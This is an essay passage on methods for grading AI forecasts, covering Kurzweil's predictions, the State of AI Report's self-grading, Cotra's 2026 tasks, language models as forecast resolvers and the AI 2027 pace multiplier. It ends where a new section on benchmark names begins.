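Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the same predictions into 108, 147 and 172 pieces, and the division affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives a score of 50% if the statements are graded separately and zero if they are graded as a single prediction that has to be entirely right.

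In this case, splitting the prediction gives Kurzweil credit for saying that most roads in 2009 would be ordinary roads. If a book contained ten such predictions, each pairing a bold claim that failed with a safe claim that held, splitting them would raise its score from 0% to 50% without adding any evidence about the author's foresight.

Splitting a forecast into separate predictions can also lower its score. Suppose a forecaster predicts a new device and describes three things people will do with it. If nobody builds the device, splitting the passage turns one failure into four. Armstrong's volunteers were unanimous on only five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and they rated all five False. Several of these concerned virtual reality, so they are partly one mistake counted several times.

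Another reader regraded Armstrong's ten random predictions and would have given Kurzweil 10% to 20% instead of 50%. The reader thought the scores differed mainly because Armstrong accepted a prediction as weakly true if most of it was right, while the reader required every part to be right. A judge can avoid choosing between these standards by grading each sentence, publishing the grades and then saying separately whether the whole prediction held. At the least, someone other than the forecaster should settle the list of statements before grading begins.

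### Thirty-four judges for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with a larger panel. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that 34 people gave 3,078 ratings of 105 statements, with 24 people rating every statement.

Judges were instructed to use their intuitive reading where the wording was ambiguous and to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. A forecast of a major pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false because the real one came later, but a forecast of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. The judges also had to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had just moved many lessons and meetings online. Kurzweil had predicted both changes for 2019, so an assessment based on the spring of 2020 would have credited him for changes caused by the pandemic.

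About 12% of the ratings of Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were True, 12% Weakly True, 10% Cannot Decide, 15% Weakly False and half or slightly more False. True and Weakly True together made up about 24%, compared with 42% for his ten-year predictions for 2009. Kurzweil probably did worse over twenty years than over ten, but a different panel judged each set, and two panels had already differed by 12 points on the 2009 predictions.

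Armstrong measured disagreement by numbering the ratings from 1 to 5 and calculating the standard deviation for each statement. Zero means everyone agreed, 1.4 means the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 means half the judges chose True and half chose False. The average was 0.97, so the judges agreed more than people choosing at random would, but they did not agree closely.

The judges disagreed most, at 1.7, about the claim that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". A judge could honestly answer True when thinking of universities in a rich country, or False when thinking of schools worldwide. This disagreement is useful because it shows that the claim is too vague to resolve. A single resolver would have chosen one reading, and the result wouldn't have shown the ambiguity.

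Kurzweil wrote in the voice of a narrator living in 2019. He said that people now fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring, and more than 46% of the judges chose Cannot Decide for this statement. One reader argued that it only set the scene, since scientists already knew it in 1999. Armstrong had included everything phrased as a claim about the future. A forecast of something already true should earn no credit for foresight, but the instructions told judges to ignore triviality.

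It's hard to say how good Kurzweil's record is without a baseline. Armstrong considered even 30% much better than chance because the predictions were not simple yes/no questions. But he had no chance rate to compare it with, and it's not obvious how to calculate one for such varied predictions. The share judged true would be more informative if the same panel had also graded other people's predictions from 1999.

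### Sixty-nine forecasts by one publisher

The State of AI Report's scale has only three levels: hit, partial and miss. A partial is right in direction but fails a specific condition. The event may have been the wrong size, the trend may have come through a different company, or a number may have approached the threshold without crossing it. By October 2026 the publisher had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. State of AI Report (2026) gives two success rates, one with no credit for partials and one with half credit. Adding full credit shows how much depends on the choice:

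| Forecasts | No credit for partials | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| 59 made in 2018–2024 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 10 made in 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

Of the latest ten forecasts, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. 2025 was the publisher's worst year of eight if partial hits get no credit, but it ties for third best if they get full credit. Ten forecasts are too few to show a real change in skill, but a reader who saw only one of these success rates could conclude that the publisher had become worse or better at forecasting, depending on which rate it was.

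The publisher grades its own forecasts and warns readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". It prints a one-line reason for each verdict, so outsiders can check them. Some of the hits are doubtful too. In 2021 it predicted that small models would match the best accuracy on *ImageNet*, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The record was 90.88%, from a model with 2.44 billion parameters. The publisher graded the forecast a hit based on a result of 89.53% from a model with 475 million, about a fifth as many. That result missed both conditions and should be a partial under the publisher's own definition. Yet the publisher did award a partial when it predicted at least five new quantum machine-learning startups and found about four.

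Two forecasts made in 2023 show the same inconsistency. The first, that somebody would investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 US election, was graded a partial on the grounds that this had not happened yet but there was still time. The second, that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, was graded a miss on the grounds that this had not quite happened yet and deserved another year.

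The publisher also says it never edits the original wording. But according to its scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened one forecast, about a large AI company acquiring a chip company, to "acquires or builds". The publisher graded the forecast a hit partly because large cloud companies were building their own chips.

One forecast was that opposition to data centres would sweep the US and sway some elections in 2026. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that the grade was partial because the effect on the November elections was still unresolved. The elections had not taken place, so "open" would have been a better verdict than "partial", which also covers forecasts that came half true.

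These cases don't overturn the record. Regrading the ImageNet forecast as a partial would lower the half-credit rate for all 69 forecasts from 57.2% to 56.5%. An outside reader's verdicts in *2025 state of ai report and predictions* also match the publisher's on four forecasts from 2024, about humanoid robots, Apple's research, a paper written by AI and a hit video game. But all four were fairly clear, and self-grading is most likely to go wrong on unclear cases.

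### Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included ten tasks in five areas. In each area she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Her review in Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the position on 13 August, with more than four months left:

| Task | Her probability | Position in August |
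|---|---|---|
| Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Met |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Met |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel, a story game with choices | 80% | Probably met |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close, not yet met |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer-science venue | 20% | Ambiguous, "beaten in spirit" |
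| Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not met |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not met |
| Make a short film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not met |
| Make a long text game or visual novel as good as ones she admires | 20% | Not met |

The forecast about the mathematics paper is the hardest to grade. In the preceding months, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof-checking software had verified the results. Cotra at first thought this plainly met her forecast. When she said so on X, several people replied that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper. She now calls the forecast ambiguous but considers it beaten in spirit, because she was mostly thinking about the mathematics when she made it.

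A judge who followed the exact wording would say that "write a paper" includes the writing. Cotra's verdict of Yes relies on her memory of what she meant, which nobody else can check. But the verdict isn't self-serving in the usual way, since she had given the task only a 20% chance and a Yes makes her forecast look worse. A critic could reply that a Yes also supports her wider view that AI is advancing quickly, so she may have had an interest in either verdict.

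If the year had ended on 13 August, her Brier score would have depended heavily on the verdicts for her two unclear tasks, the visual novel and the video. Assuming AI could organise the party and had not met the paper forecast, counting the visual novel as Yes and the video as No would give her an average of 0.10 over the ten tasks. The opposite verdicts on those two would give 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

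The wording of her forecast also changed. The January version in Planned Obsolescence required a win rate at *Slay the Spire 2* comparable to a top player's. The version quoted in August compares the AI with a top player who has played for 50 hours, which is an easier standard. The change made no difference this time, because the agents she found, which used software designed for the game, won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and lost all 21 at a slightly higher one.

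### Language models as judges

In January Cotra planned to rely on friends who understood AI well if a forecast proved hard to test. In August she delegated much of the work to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Their answers matched on the two game-design tasks but differed on the birthday party. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised a party without anybody documenting it, while Sol's was that the forecast had probably not yet been met. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but called the result unclear.

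The dispute was more about whether an ability has to be publicly shown than about facts. Cotra's standard for this seems to vary. She suspected that people had put more work into the AI-made visual novels on sale than writing a one-paragraph prompt, but she accepted that a good harness could probably produce one from such a prompt. For the party, the same reasoning led only to a grade of "unclear".

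Fable's first answer was also that AI had met the four-minute video forecast. When Cotra asked both models for the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Requiring a named piece of evidence for every Yes seems sensible for human judges too.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement here of how well language models resolve forecasts. The researchers work at FutureSearch, which built the system they tested. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved 1,499 questions. They disagreed on 131, which an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 settled. A human forecaster then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. From this the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from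 1.6% to 9.8%.

An accuracy of 95% is good enough to be useful, particularly since the human needed an average of 13 minutes per question. But the system had already rejected most candidate questions, keeping only those that another AI agent rated "great" for lack of ambiguity. The questions were mostly about politics, courts and markets, and a resolver that always answered No would have been right on about 71% of them. High accuracy on such questions is little evidence that a model can judge whether a visual novel is "decent".

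The errors also show a common bias. The three Gemini agents on their own would not have annulled any questions, though the human concluded that three of the 100 should be annulled. Gemini tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. Three judges with the same bias will often agree and still be wrong. If each judge made mistakes 20% of the time, a majority of three would be wrong only about 10% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 20% of the time if they all made the same ones.

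The prompt also affects a model's verdicts. Two of the Gemini agents had identical prompts and disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while the third had a different prompt and disagreed with each of them on 100 or slightly more. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should therefore publish the prompt with the verdict and try more than one wording.

### Letting a future panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, and its LEAP panel will later vote on which scenario happened. The institute's staff defended this design because people may well disagree about the answer in 2030, and a vote produces a number that the institute can use to score the forecasts.

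The institute first reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress, but they were expected shares of the vote. A footnote gave a third interpretation, the probability that panellists would choose "rapid".

A panellist's forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can differ from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another panellist who is sure that progress will be middling and that 26% of the panel will misjudge it as rapid should also answer 26%, despite seeing no chance of rapid progress.

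The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the first panellist does best by answering 26%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 10%, because that is the share the panellist thinks most likely. At least one respondent admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too.

The institute corrected its report, but we still can't tell from the correction how respondents understood the question. One critic suggested asking respondents first for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability that it will get the most votes, and then for the share of votes they expect it to get if it happens. The vote could settle the last two answers, and the first would record what respondents believe.

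The vote also measures only which of the three scenarios fits best, so a respondent who expects less progress than the "slow" scenario describes still has to choose one of them. Critics thought this was a serious problem because even the slow scenario has AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. If most of the panel chooses "slow" in 2030, that won't show that AI can do those jobs.

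### A scale for how closely the evidence fits

A grade such as "partial" or "weakly true" combines two judgements, what the evidence shows and how directly it tests the forecast, and it helps to record them separately. The ImageNet result tested the forecast directly and showed that it had narrowly failed. The mathematical proofs were impressive but covered only part of what Cotra had forecast.

The State of AI Report's three kinds of "partial" grade are a rough attempt to describe how well a result fits a forecast, but they don't cover test conditions or verification. The following scale, which is an illustration and not an established standard, uses the six points on which a result can miss a forecast: ability, sample of tasks, test conditions, threshold, date and verification.

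| Level | How the result compares with the forecast |
|---|---|
| Exact | It fits the wording on all six points. |
| Equivalent | It differs on at least one point, but the difference could not have changed the verdict. |
| Close proxy | It covers the right ability and a fair sample of tasks, but a gap in the conditions, threshold, date or verification could have changed the verdict. |
| Loose proxy | It covers only part of the ability or an unrepresentative sample of tasks. |
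| Match in name only | It shares a label with the forecast, but nobody has shown that it bears on the ability. |

On this scale, the Cybench result with one task missing counts as equivalent, because the forecast would have been wrong whatever the result on that task. The invented LedgerTest result counts as a loose proxy, because the benchmark tests only one part of a bookkeeper's work.

Cotra's *Pokémon* and mathematics forecasts come out differently:

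| Point | *Pokémon* | Mathematics paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Fits: the forecast named the game | Partly fits: proofs, but not the writing |
| Tasks | Fits: a whole game | Real open questions, but not whole papers |
| Conditions | Her review doesn't describe the harness | Her review doesn't say how much people helped |
| Threshold | No measurement of ten-year-olds | No verdict from a top journal or conference |
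| Date | Fits | Fits |
| Verification | Her review doesn't say who checked | Proof-checking software |
| Level | Close proxy | Loose proxy |

For *Pokémon*, the best evidence is that Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June after about 50 hours of play. Cotra thinks a typical ten-year-old would take about as long. She adds that the model probably used much less computation than a child's brain, though her January wording didn't mention computation. Describing the harness and timing some children would be enough to raise this result's grade to "equivalent" or "exact", or to show that the forecast was not yet met.

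The mathematics forecast can move up a level if the judge explicitly assumes that Cotra meant the ability to find publishable mathematics. The proofs are a close proxy for that ability, though it remains open whether the results are important enough for a top venue. They are only a loose proxy for the ability to write a publishable paper, however good the mathematics is. Calling the forecast "beaten in spirit" assumes the first reading, and the scale lets someone who prefers the second see exactly where they disagree.

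Judges could still argue about whether a sample of tasks is fair or whether a gap could have changed the verdict. The scale has no track record, and it would be worth testing whether people who apply it separately assign the same levels.

### Judges who disagree and grades that flatter

The most common objection to graded judgement is that the result depends on who judges. Using several judges reduces the random variation in the average rating. About 29 people rated each of Kurzweil's statements for 2019. The ratings for a typical statement had a standard deviation of 0.97, so their average has a standard error of only about 0.18 on the five-point scale. But more judges of the same kind wouldn't have closed the gap between Armstrong's group and Youtopia's. Addressing that gap would take judges with different views of the forecaster and of AI, and a report of each group's results as well as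 the average.

Judges also should not see each other's verdicts, the forecaster's name or the stated probability. Armstrong's volunteers knew they were grading Kurzweil, whose reputation could have influenced them either way. It is difficult to hide who made a famous prediction, though it should be easy enough for the thousands of ordinary forecasts people make in surveys.

Publishing the reasons for verdicts lets readers find the bad ones, though it doesn't prevent them. Readers can see the problems with the State of AI Report's grades only because its publisher prints the evidence, and a forecaster who published just "57%" would have looked more consistent.

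Judges can also say in advance what would change their minds. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that open-source AI would fade. One grader marked this prediction wrong because open models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, but promised to reconsider if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models. A commenter who thought the gap was much larger could then argue about its size instead of the grader's motives.

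The objection that partial credit makes forecasters look too accurate depends partly on how the score is calculated. Suppose someone gives an event an 80% chance and the judge can't decide whether it happened. Recording the outcome as one half gives a Brier score of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, while averaging the scores for Yes (0.04) and No (0.64) gives 0.34. In Cotra's case, recording the party and the paper as halves would give her an average of 0.11 over the ten tasks, while averaging over the possible verdicts gives 0.16, so the halves would make her look more accurate only because the judge is unsure.

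Half credit is more defensible when an event half happened, but forecasters need to know beforehand that judges may give it, because it changes the question they are answering. Someone who sees a 40% chance of a full hit, a 40% chance of a partial hit and a 20% chance of a miss should forecast 40% if only full hits count and 60% if partial hits count as half.

Publishing the number of hits, partial hits and misses is an easier remedy for simple success rates, because readers can then decide how much credit to give a partial hit. The State of AI Report publishes all three numbers. Kurzweil's supporters mostly repeat the 86% figure, which counts late predictions as hits.

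None of these scales handles late predictions well. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. The prediction did miss its deadline, but forecasts that never came close get the same grade. Armstrong suggests regrading Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 in 2029, in case he was ten years too early, and in 2039, in case he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Many of the predictions would stay true once they became true, so his score will probably rise even if neither explanation is right, and it will be more useful to record when each one came true.

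## The view that forecasts should be scored by distance and pace

The best score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was 80.9%. If one person had forecast at least 82% and another at least 99%, both would have been wrong, the first by about one point and the second by about 18. Under a yes/no verdict, the two misses would count the same, and judges could disagree about whether either forecast deserved a "partial". But everyone who subtracts the actual score from the forecast gets the same answer.

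People who score forecasts by distance can report the *signed error*, which is the actual value minus the forecast. It is positive if AI did better than forecast and negative if it did worse. The sign lets readers correct for a consistent error. If someone's predicted dates are reliably three months too early, a reader can add three months.

The average of signed errors measures bias, but it can understate how far off a typical forecast was, because opposite errors cancel. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed, the error was −7 points on SWE-bench Verified and +20 on Cybench. The signed average is +6.5 points, but ignoring the sign, the forecasts missed by an average of 13.5 points.

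### Dollars, ratios and months

A distance can look large or small depending on its unit. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted annualized AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leo do*, a review of his predictions, called this his clearest miss because the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two didn't seem so bad, especially with months left, and the reviewer softened the wording.

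Forecast errors can also be measured in time. If revenue doubles every year, it takes about nine months to grow from $60 billion to $100 billion. If it grows sixfold every year, it takes about three and a half months. The same shortfall in dollars is a much smaller error in time when an industry is growing faster.

Measuring in months also makes it possible to compare forecasts about different things, such as revenue and test scores. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, but in Todd's view only a little. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. At the slow end of that range, their forecasts were a year off,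 and progress was only a third as fast as they had predicted.

### How the pace multiplier works

It is natural to judge a forecast that describes a whole path by how fast events follow that path. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published such a forecast, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. It describes AI progress from 2025 to 2027 and gives figures for revenue, computing power and benchmark scores along the way. They chose to be concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague.

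The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, describes its method in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Forecasters write a detailed trajectory and later check whether events are roughly following it or taking an entirely different course. If events are following it, the forecasters estimate how fast and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

The estimate of speed is the *pace multiplier*, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the forecast predicted. A value of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. A simple way to calculate it is:

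pace = months of the scenario covered / months that have really passed

If eight months have passed and reality stands where the scenario stood after 5.2 months, the pace is 5.2 / 8 = 0.65.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario forecast a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI reached that level in October, after six months. By the formula above, the pace was 2 / 6, or about 0.33. A company's valuation moves in jumps, when investors buy shares, so the same calculation could have given a much lower figure a month earlier.

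A slower pace and a fixed delay lead to different predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent review, concluded at the end of September 2025 that progress was about one month behind the scenario. Six months had passed, so the pace was about 0.83 times the scenario's. If that pace continued, events that the scenario places in December 2027 would happen about six months late. If the delay stayed at one month, they would happen in January 2028. Six months of data are hardly enough to tell a slower pace from a fixed delay.

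### How fast reality followed AI 2027 in 2025

The AI Futures Project's overall estimate for 2025 was that progress on quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The individual results varied widely:

| Quantity | Scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
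| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
| Length of coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Two different forecast lines | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Computing power | Several forecasts | Largest training run uncertain | Mostly on pace |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Faster than at the start | About the level first assumed for the start | Behind |

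On SWE-bench Verified, AI had gained 2.5 points by mid-2025, about a fifth of the predicted 13. By the end of the year it had gained 8.9, so most of the mid-year shortfall was a delay.

The two figures for task length come from the same measurements, which the group adjusted for a new edition of METR's tests. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph it had shown readers, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the right one for judging the group's published forecast, because readers had no other line to rely on. The corrected trajectory makes more sense for projecting future progress.

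The result for AI's effect on research has a similar problem. When the group wrote the scenario, it overestimated how much AI was already helping. Suppose forecasters believe that AI speeds up research by 30% and predict 50% a year later. They then learn that the true starting figure was 10%, and a year later it is 30%. Comparing growth gives a pace of 1, because the figure rose by the predicted 20 points. Comparing levels gives a pace of 0, because the figure has only reached the 30% they thought they were starting from. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had seen significant progress during 2025, though with great uncertainty about the level. Reporting the error in the starting point separately from the speed would have made this clear.

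### Seven forecasts out of fifteen

The 65% figure depends on how the group averaged its results. The group sorted the forecasts into categories and averaged across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual forecasts instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Seven of the 15 individual forecasts concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so the mean pace depends on how much weight that category gets. As a hypothetical example, if those seven forecasts had an average pace of 0.95 and the other eight averaged 0.575, the mean of all 15 would be 0.75. If computing power were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and each of the others averaged 0.575, the mean would be 0.65.

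The group preferred the average by category because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress. It is mainly unsure what abilities a given amount of computing power will produce, and it can track those abilities more directly. That's sensible, but someone checking whether the scenario had predicted the data-centre boom correctly would have good reason to choose different weights.

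The choice moves the end of the group's projection by almost a year. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, by the same arithmetic, it would end in about July 2028. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved its own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

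A forecaster can make a score less open to dispute by choosing the weights before the results are known and publishing every individual result so that others can try different weights. The AI Futures Project did publish its individual results, and it reported the higher averages along with its reason for preferring the lower ones.

### A new list of quantities

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They used 75% for their projections.

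The rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that AI progress accelerated, because the list of forecasts also changed. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group had removed the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 and the computing forecasts for late 2025. Removing slow benchmark results would tend to raise the average, and removing on-schedule computing results would tend to lower it. A comparison over time would need the same forecasts in both editions, or at least an estimate of how much the removals changed the result.

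The largest error in August was about public attention to AI. A survey showed no increase, though the authors thought AI had become much more prominent over the year and wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure. In the comments, someone from the team suggested that they perhaps should have left this category out, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace.

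I think the argument for leaving out public attention is right for estimating when AI will reach some ability. But the scenario also made a claim about public attention, and anyone grading the scenario as a whole should count that miss. It's also risky to drop a measure after learning that the scenario did worst on it, however good the reason. One reader trusted the survey more than the authors' impression, since the authors mostly hear from people who already care about AI. The authors agreed that readers with no other information should do the same.

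By November, the estimate had changed again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. They calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. On this measure, reality had covered 24 months of the scenario in the 19 months since its publication, a pace of about 1.26.

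This 1.26 describes one quantity at one company, whereas the August figure of 70–90% averages many quantities, so it is not an update of that figure. The estimate is also very uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, AI's contribution to research matters more than most of the other measures to a forecast of when AI will automate that research, and in August it was far behind the rest.

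Other data from the same autumn suggest a much slower pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success. From June to October, it grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted. His comparison covers four months at one company, so it is also weak evidence about long-run speed. But the scenario would seem much too fast to a reader who used only Naam's measure, and too slow to one who used only the estimate for Anthropic.

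### Errors in opposite directions

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament tests more broadly whether errors depend on the kind of quantity being forecast. Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the platform's combined forecast for each question as it stood when the question closed.

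The analysis covers continuous questions, on which forecasters spread their probability over a range of numbers. Direction can therefore be measured without choosing a unit. If a forecast gave a 90% chance to values below the result, the result is at the forecast's 90th percentile and the forecast was too low. Over many unbiased forecasts, the results should be spread evenly from the lowest percentile to the highest. Prieto reversed the scale for questions on which a lower number meant faster progress.

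With all the questions together, Prieto found no evidence of bias. The separate categories looked different:

| What the questions were about | Direction of the error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Forecasters underestimated progress |
| Computing power | Forecasters overestimated progress |
| Number of research papers | Forecasters overestimated progress |
| Economic indicators | Slight overestimate, consistent with no bias |

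The forecasters were too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about computing power. A single figure for "AI progress" would have made them look unbiased, because the two errors cancelled out.

When forecasters were too optimistic, they often missed by a lot. The result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th, though if their forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have been four times as likely to fall between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th.

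Prieto doubts that all these quantities are very informative about AI. One computing measure covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines, and the largest errors in the computing forecasts came from temporary jumps in the price of graphics chips. In the forum discussion, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but thought the evidence of bias in the other categories was much weaker.

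Applying the same corrections in 2025 would also have been a mistake. *AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated revenue, the reverse of the earlier pattern for benchmarks and economic indicators.

Prieto also measured overall accuracy and found an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. On these questions, a score of zero means that the forecast gave the true value the same probability as a flat forecast, which treats every value in the range as equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, an average of 0.701 means that forecasts typically gave the true value about 1.6 times as much probability as a flat forecast, and 2.17 means about 4.5 times.

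Peter Mühlbacher, who then worked for Metaculus, objected that the comparison was unfair. Many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for the site, so forecasters had less information. He also warned against reading too much into Prieto's finding that about 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice gives the true result more probability than a flat forecast does only two times out of three, because the sum is sometimes an unlikely number such as 2 or 12.

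### Scales and ceilings

Critics of the pace multiplier point out that it can depend on the scale used. Suppose a scenario predicts that a company's revenue will rise from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, and revenue actually reaches $20 billion. The pace is 0.33 on a linear scale, because the company gained a third of the predicted dollars, but 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, because revenue doubled once instead of twice.

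The formula in months avoids this problem if the scenario gives a figure for every month, because it uses the date when the scenario's revenue passed $20 billion. If the scenario gives only the first and last figures, someone has to estimate the ones in between. A straight line passes $20 billion after four months and steady doubling passes it after six, which gives the same two answers as before. Lifland and colleagues consider steady exponential growth a reasonable default for many AI measures. This seems right for revenue, but a percentage score can't keep doubling.

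The upper limit of a benchmark causes a different distortion. For example, faulty marking on 5% of a test's tasks could prevent any system from scoring above 95%. If a scenario reaches 95% after 11 months and 96% after 12, while real systems reach 95% and stay there, the measured pace after 12 months is 11 / 12, or 0.92. It falls to 0.46 after 24 months and 0.31 after 36, even if AI has improved enormously in the meantime. Just below the limit, the scenario's curve is so flat that a difference of a few tasks can also look like months of progress.

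The usual remedy is to stop using a benchmark once scores are near the maximum and rely instead on measures with no fixed upper limit, such as revenue or task length. Forecasters should state in advance when they'll drop a benchmark. Otherwise, they could wait to see whether dropping it would improve their record. Measures with no upper limit aren't a complete solution, though. The AI Futures Project expects task length to become harder to measure as AI improves.

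### Claims without numbers

Much of *AI 2027* contains no numbers. The AI Futures Project assessed those passages separately, in words, and judged most of them to be on pace. The scenario described mid-2025 agents that could order a meal or add up a budget but struggled to attract many users, and the group considered this correct. The group had expected the leading US company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated the real lead at zero to two months. It also noted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was an easy prediction because it was already true at publication.

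Readers were less satisfied with some of these grades. One asked how the group could grade the size of the lead without naming the company that held it. The same reader had understood "frequently", in a prediction that companies would frequently update their models, to mean every day or week, and would have given the prediction a B or B−.

A dated event can still give some information about pace. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that this did not seem to have happened by August, after 16 months. The pace for that event was therefore below 15 / 16, or 0.94. If it still hasn't happened after 30 months, the pace will be below 0.5. But a low number would be misleading if China never chooses to do this, because the method only works while events follow the scenario's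 path.

### Pace and probability

A pace multiplier also ignores how confident the forecaster was. Kokotajlo and colleagues regarded 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published the scenario, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought progress would more likely than not be slower than in the scenario, so a pace below 1 is weak evidence against their actual beliefs.

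It is easier to judge how serious a miss is when the forecast is a probability distribution. A ten-point miss is a serious error for a forecaster who was almost certain of the score to within three points, but not for one who gave a 40-point range. The log score on a continuous question accounts for this difference in confidence, and the result's percentile in the forecast distribution shows the direction of the error. Neither requires an agreed scale, apart from the one that defines the flat forecast.

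Lifland and colleagues' November update gives both kinds of measurement. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the authors' own forecasting models had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 times or more by November. If METR's estimate is right, the result was above the 96th percentile of that model's forecast, although being five months ahead of the scenario may sound like a modest error. The authors responded by looking for mistakes in the model, which a pace multiplier alone would have given them little reason to do.

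## The view that a benchmark's name is not evidence of the ability it names

Subtracting a forecast from a result only makes sense if the benchmark measures what the forecaster was talking about. The most sceptical of the four views starts from this problem. Its supporters object to an inference that people often make without noticing:

> A system did well on a test called X. Therefore, the forecast that AI would be able to do X came true.

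Inferring ability X from a score on a test called X requires the further premise that the test measures X. Few people state this premise, because the test's name seems to imply it.

The objection applies to forecasts about abilities such as reading, reasoning or programming, which someone then tries to settle with a benchmark score, but not to forecasts that specify a benchmark and a score. A prediction of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, for example, is right or wrong about that score regardless of what the benchmark is called.

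### Wishful mnemonics

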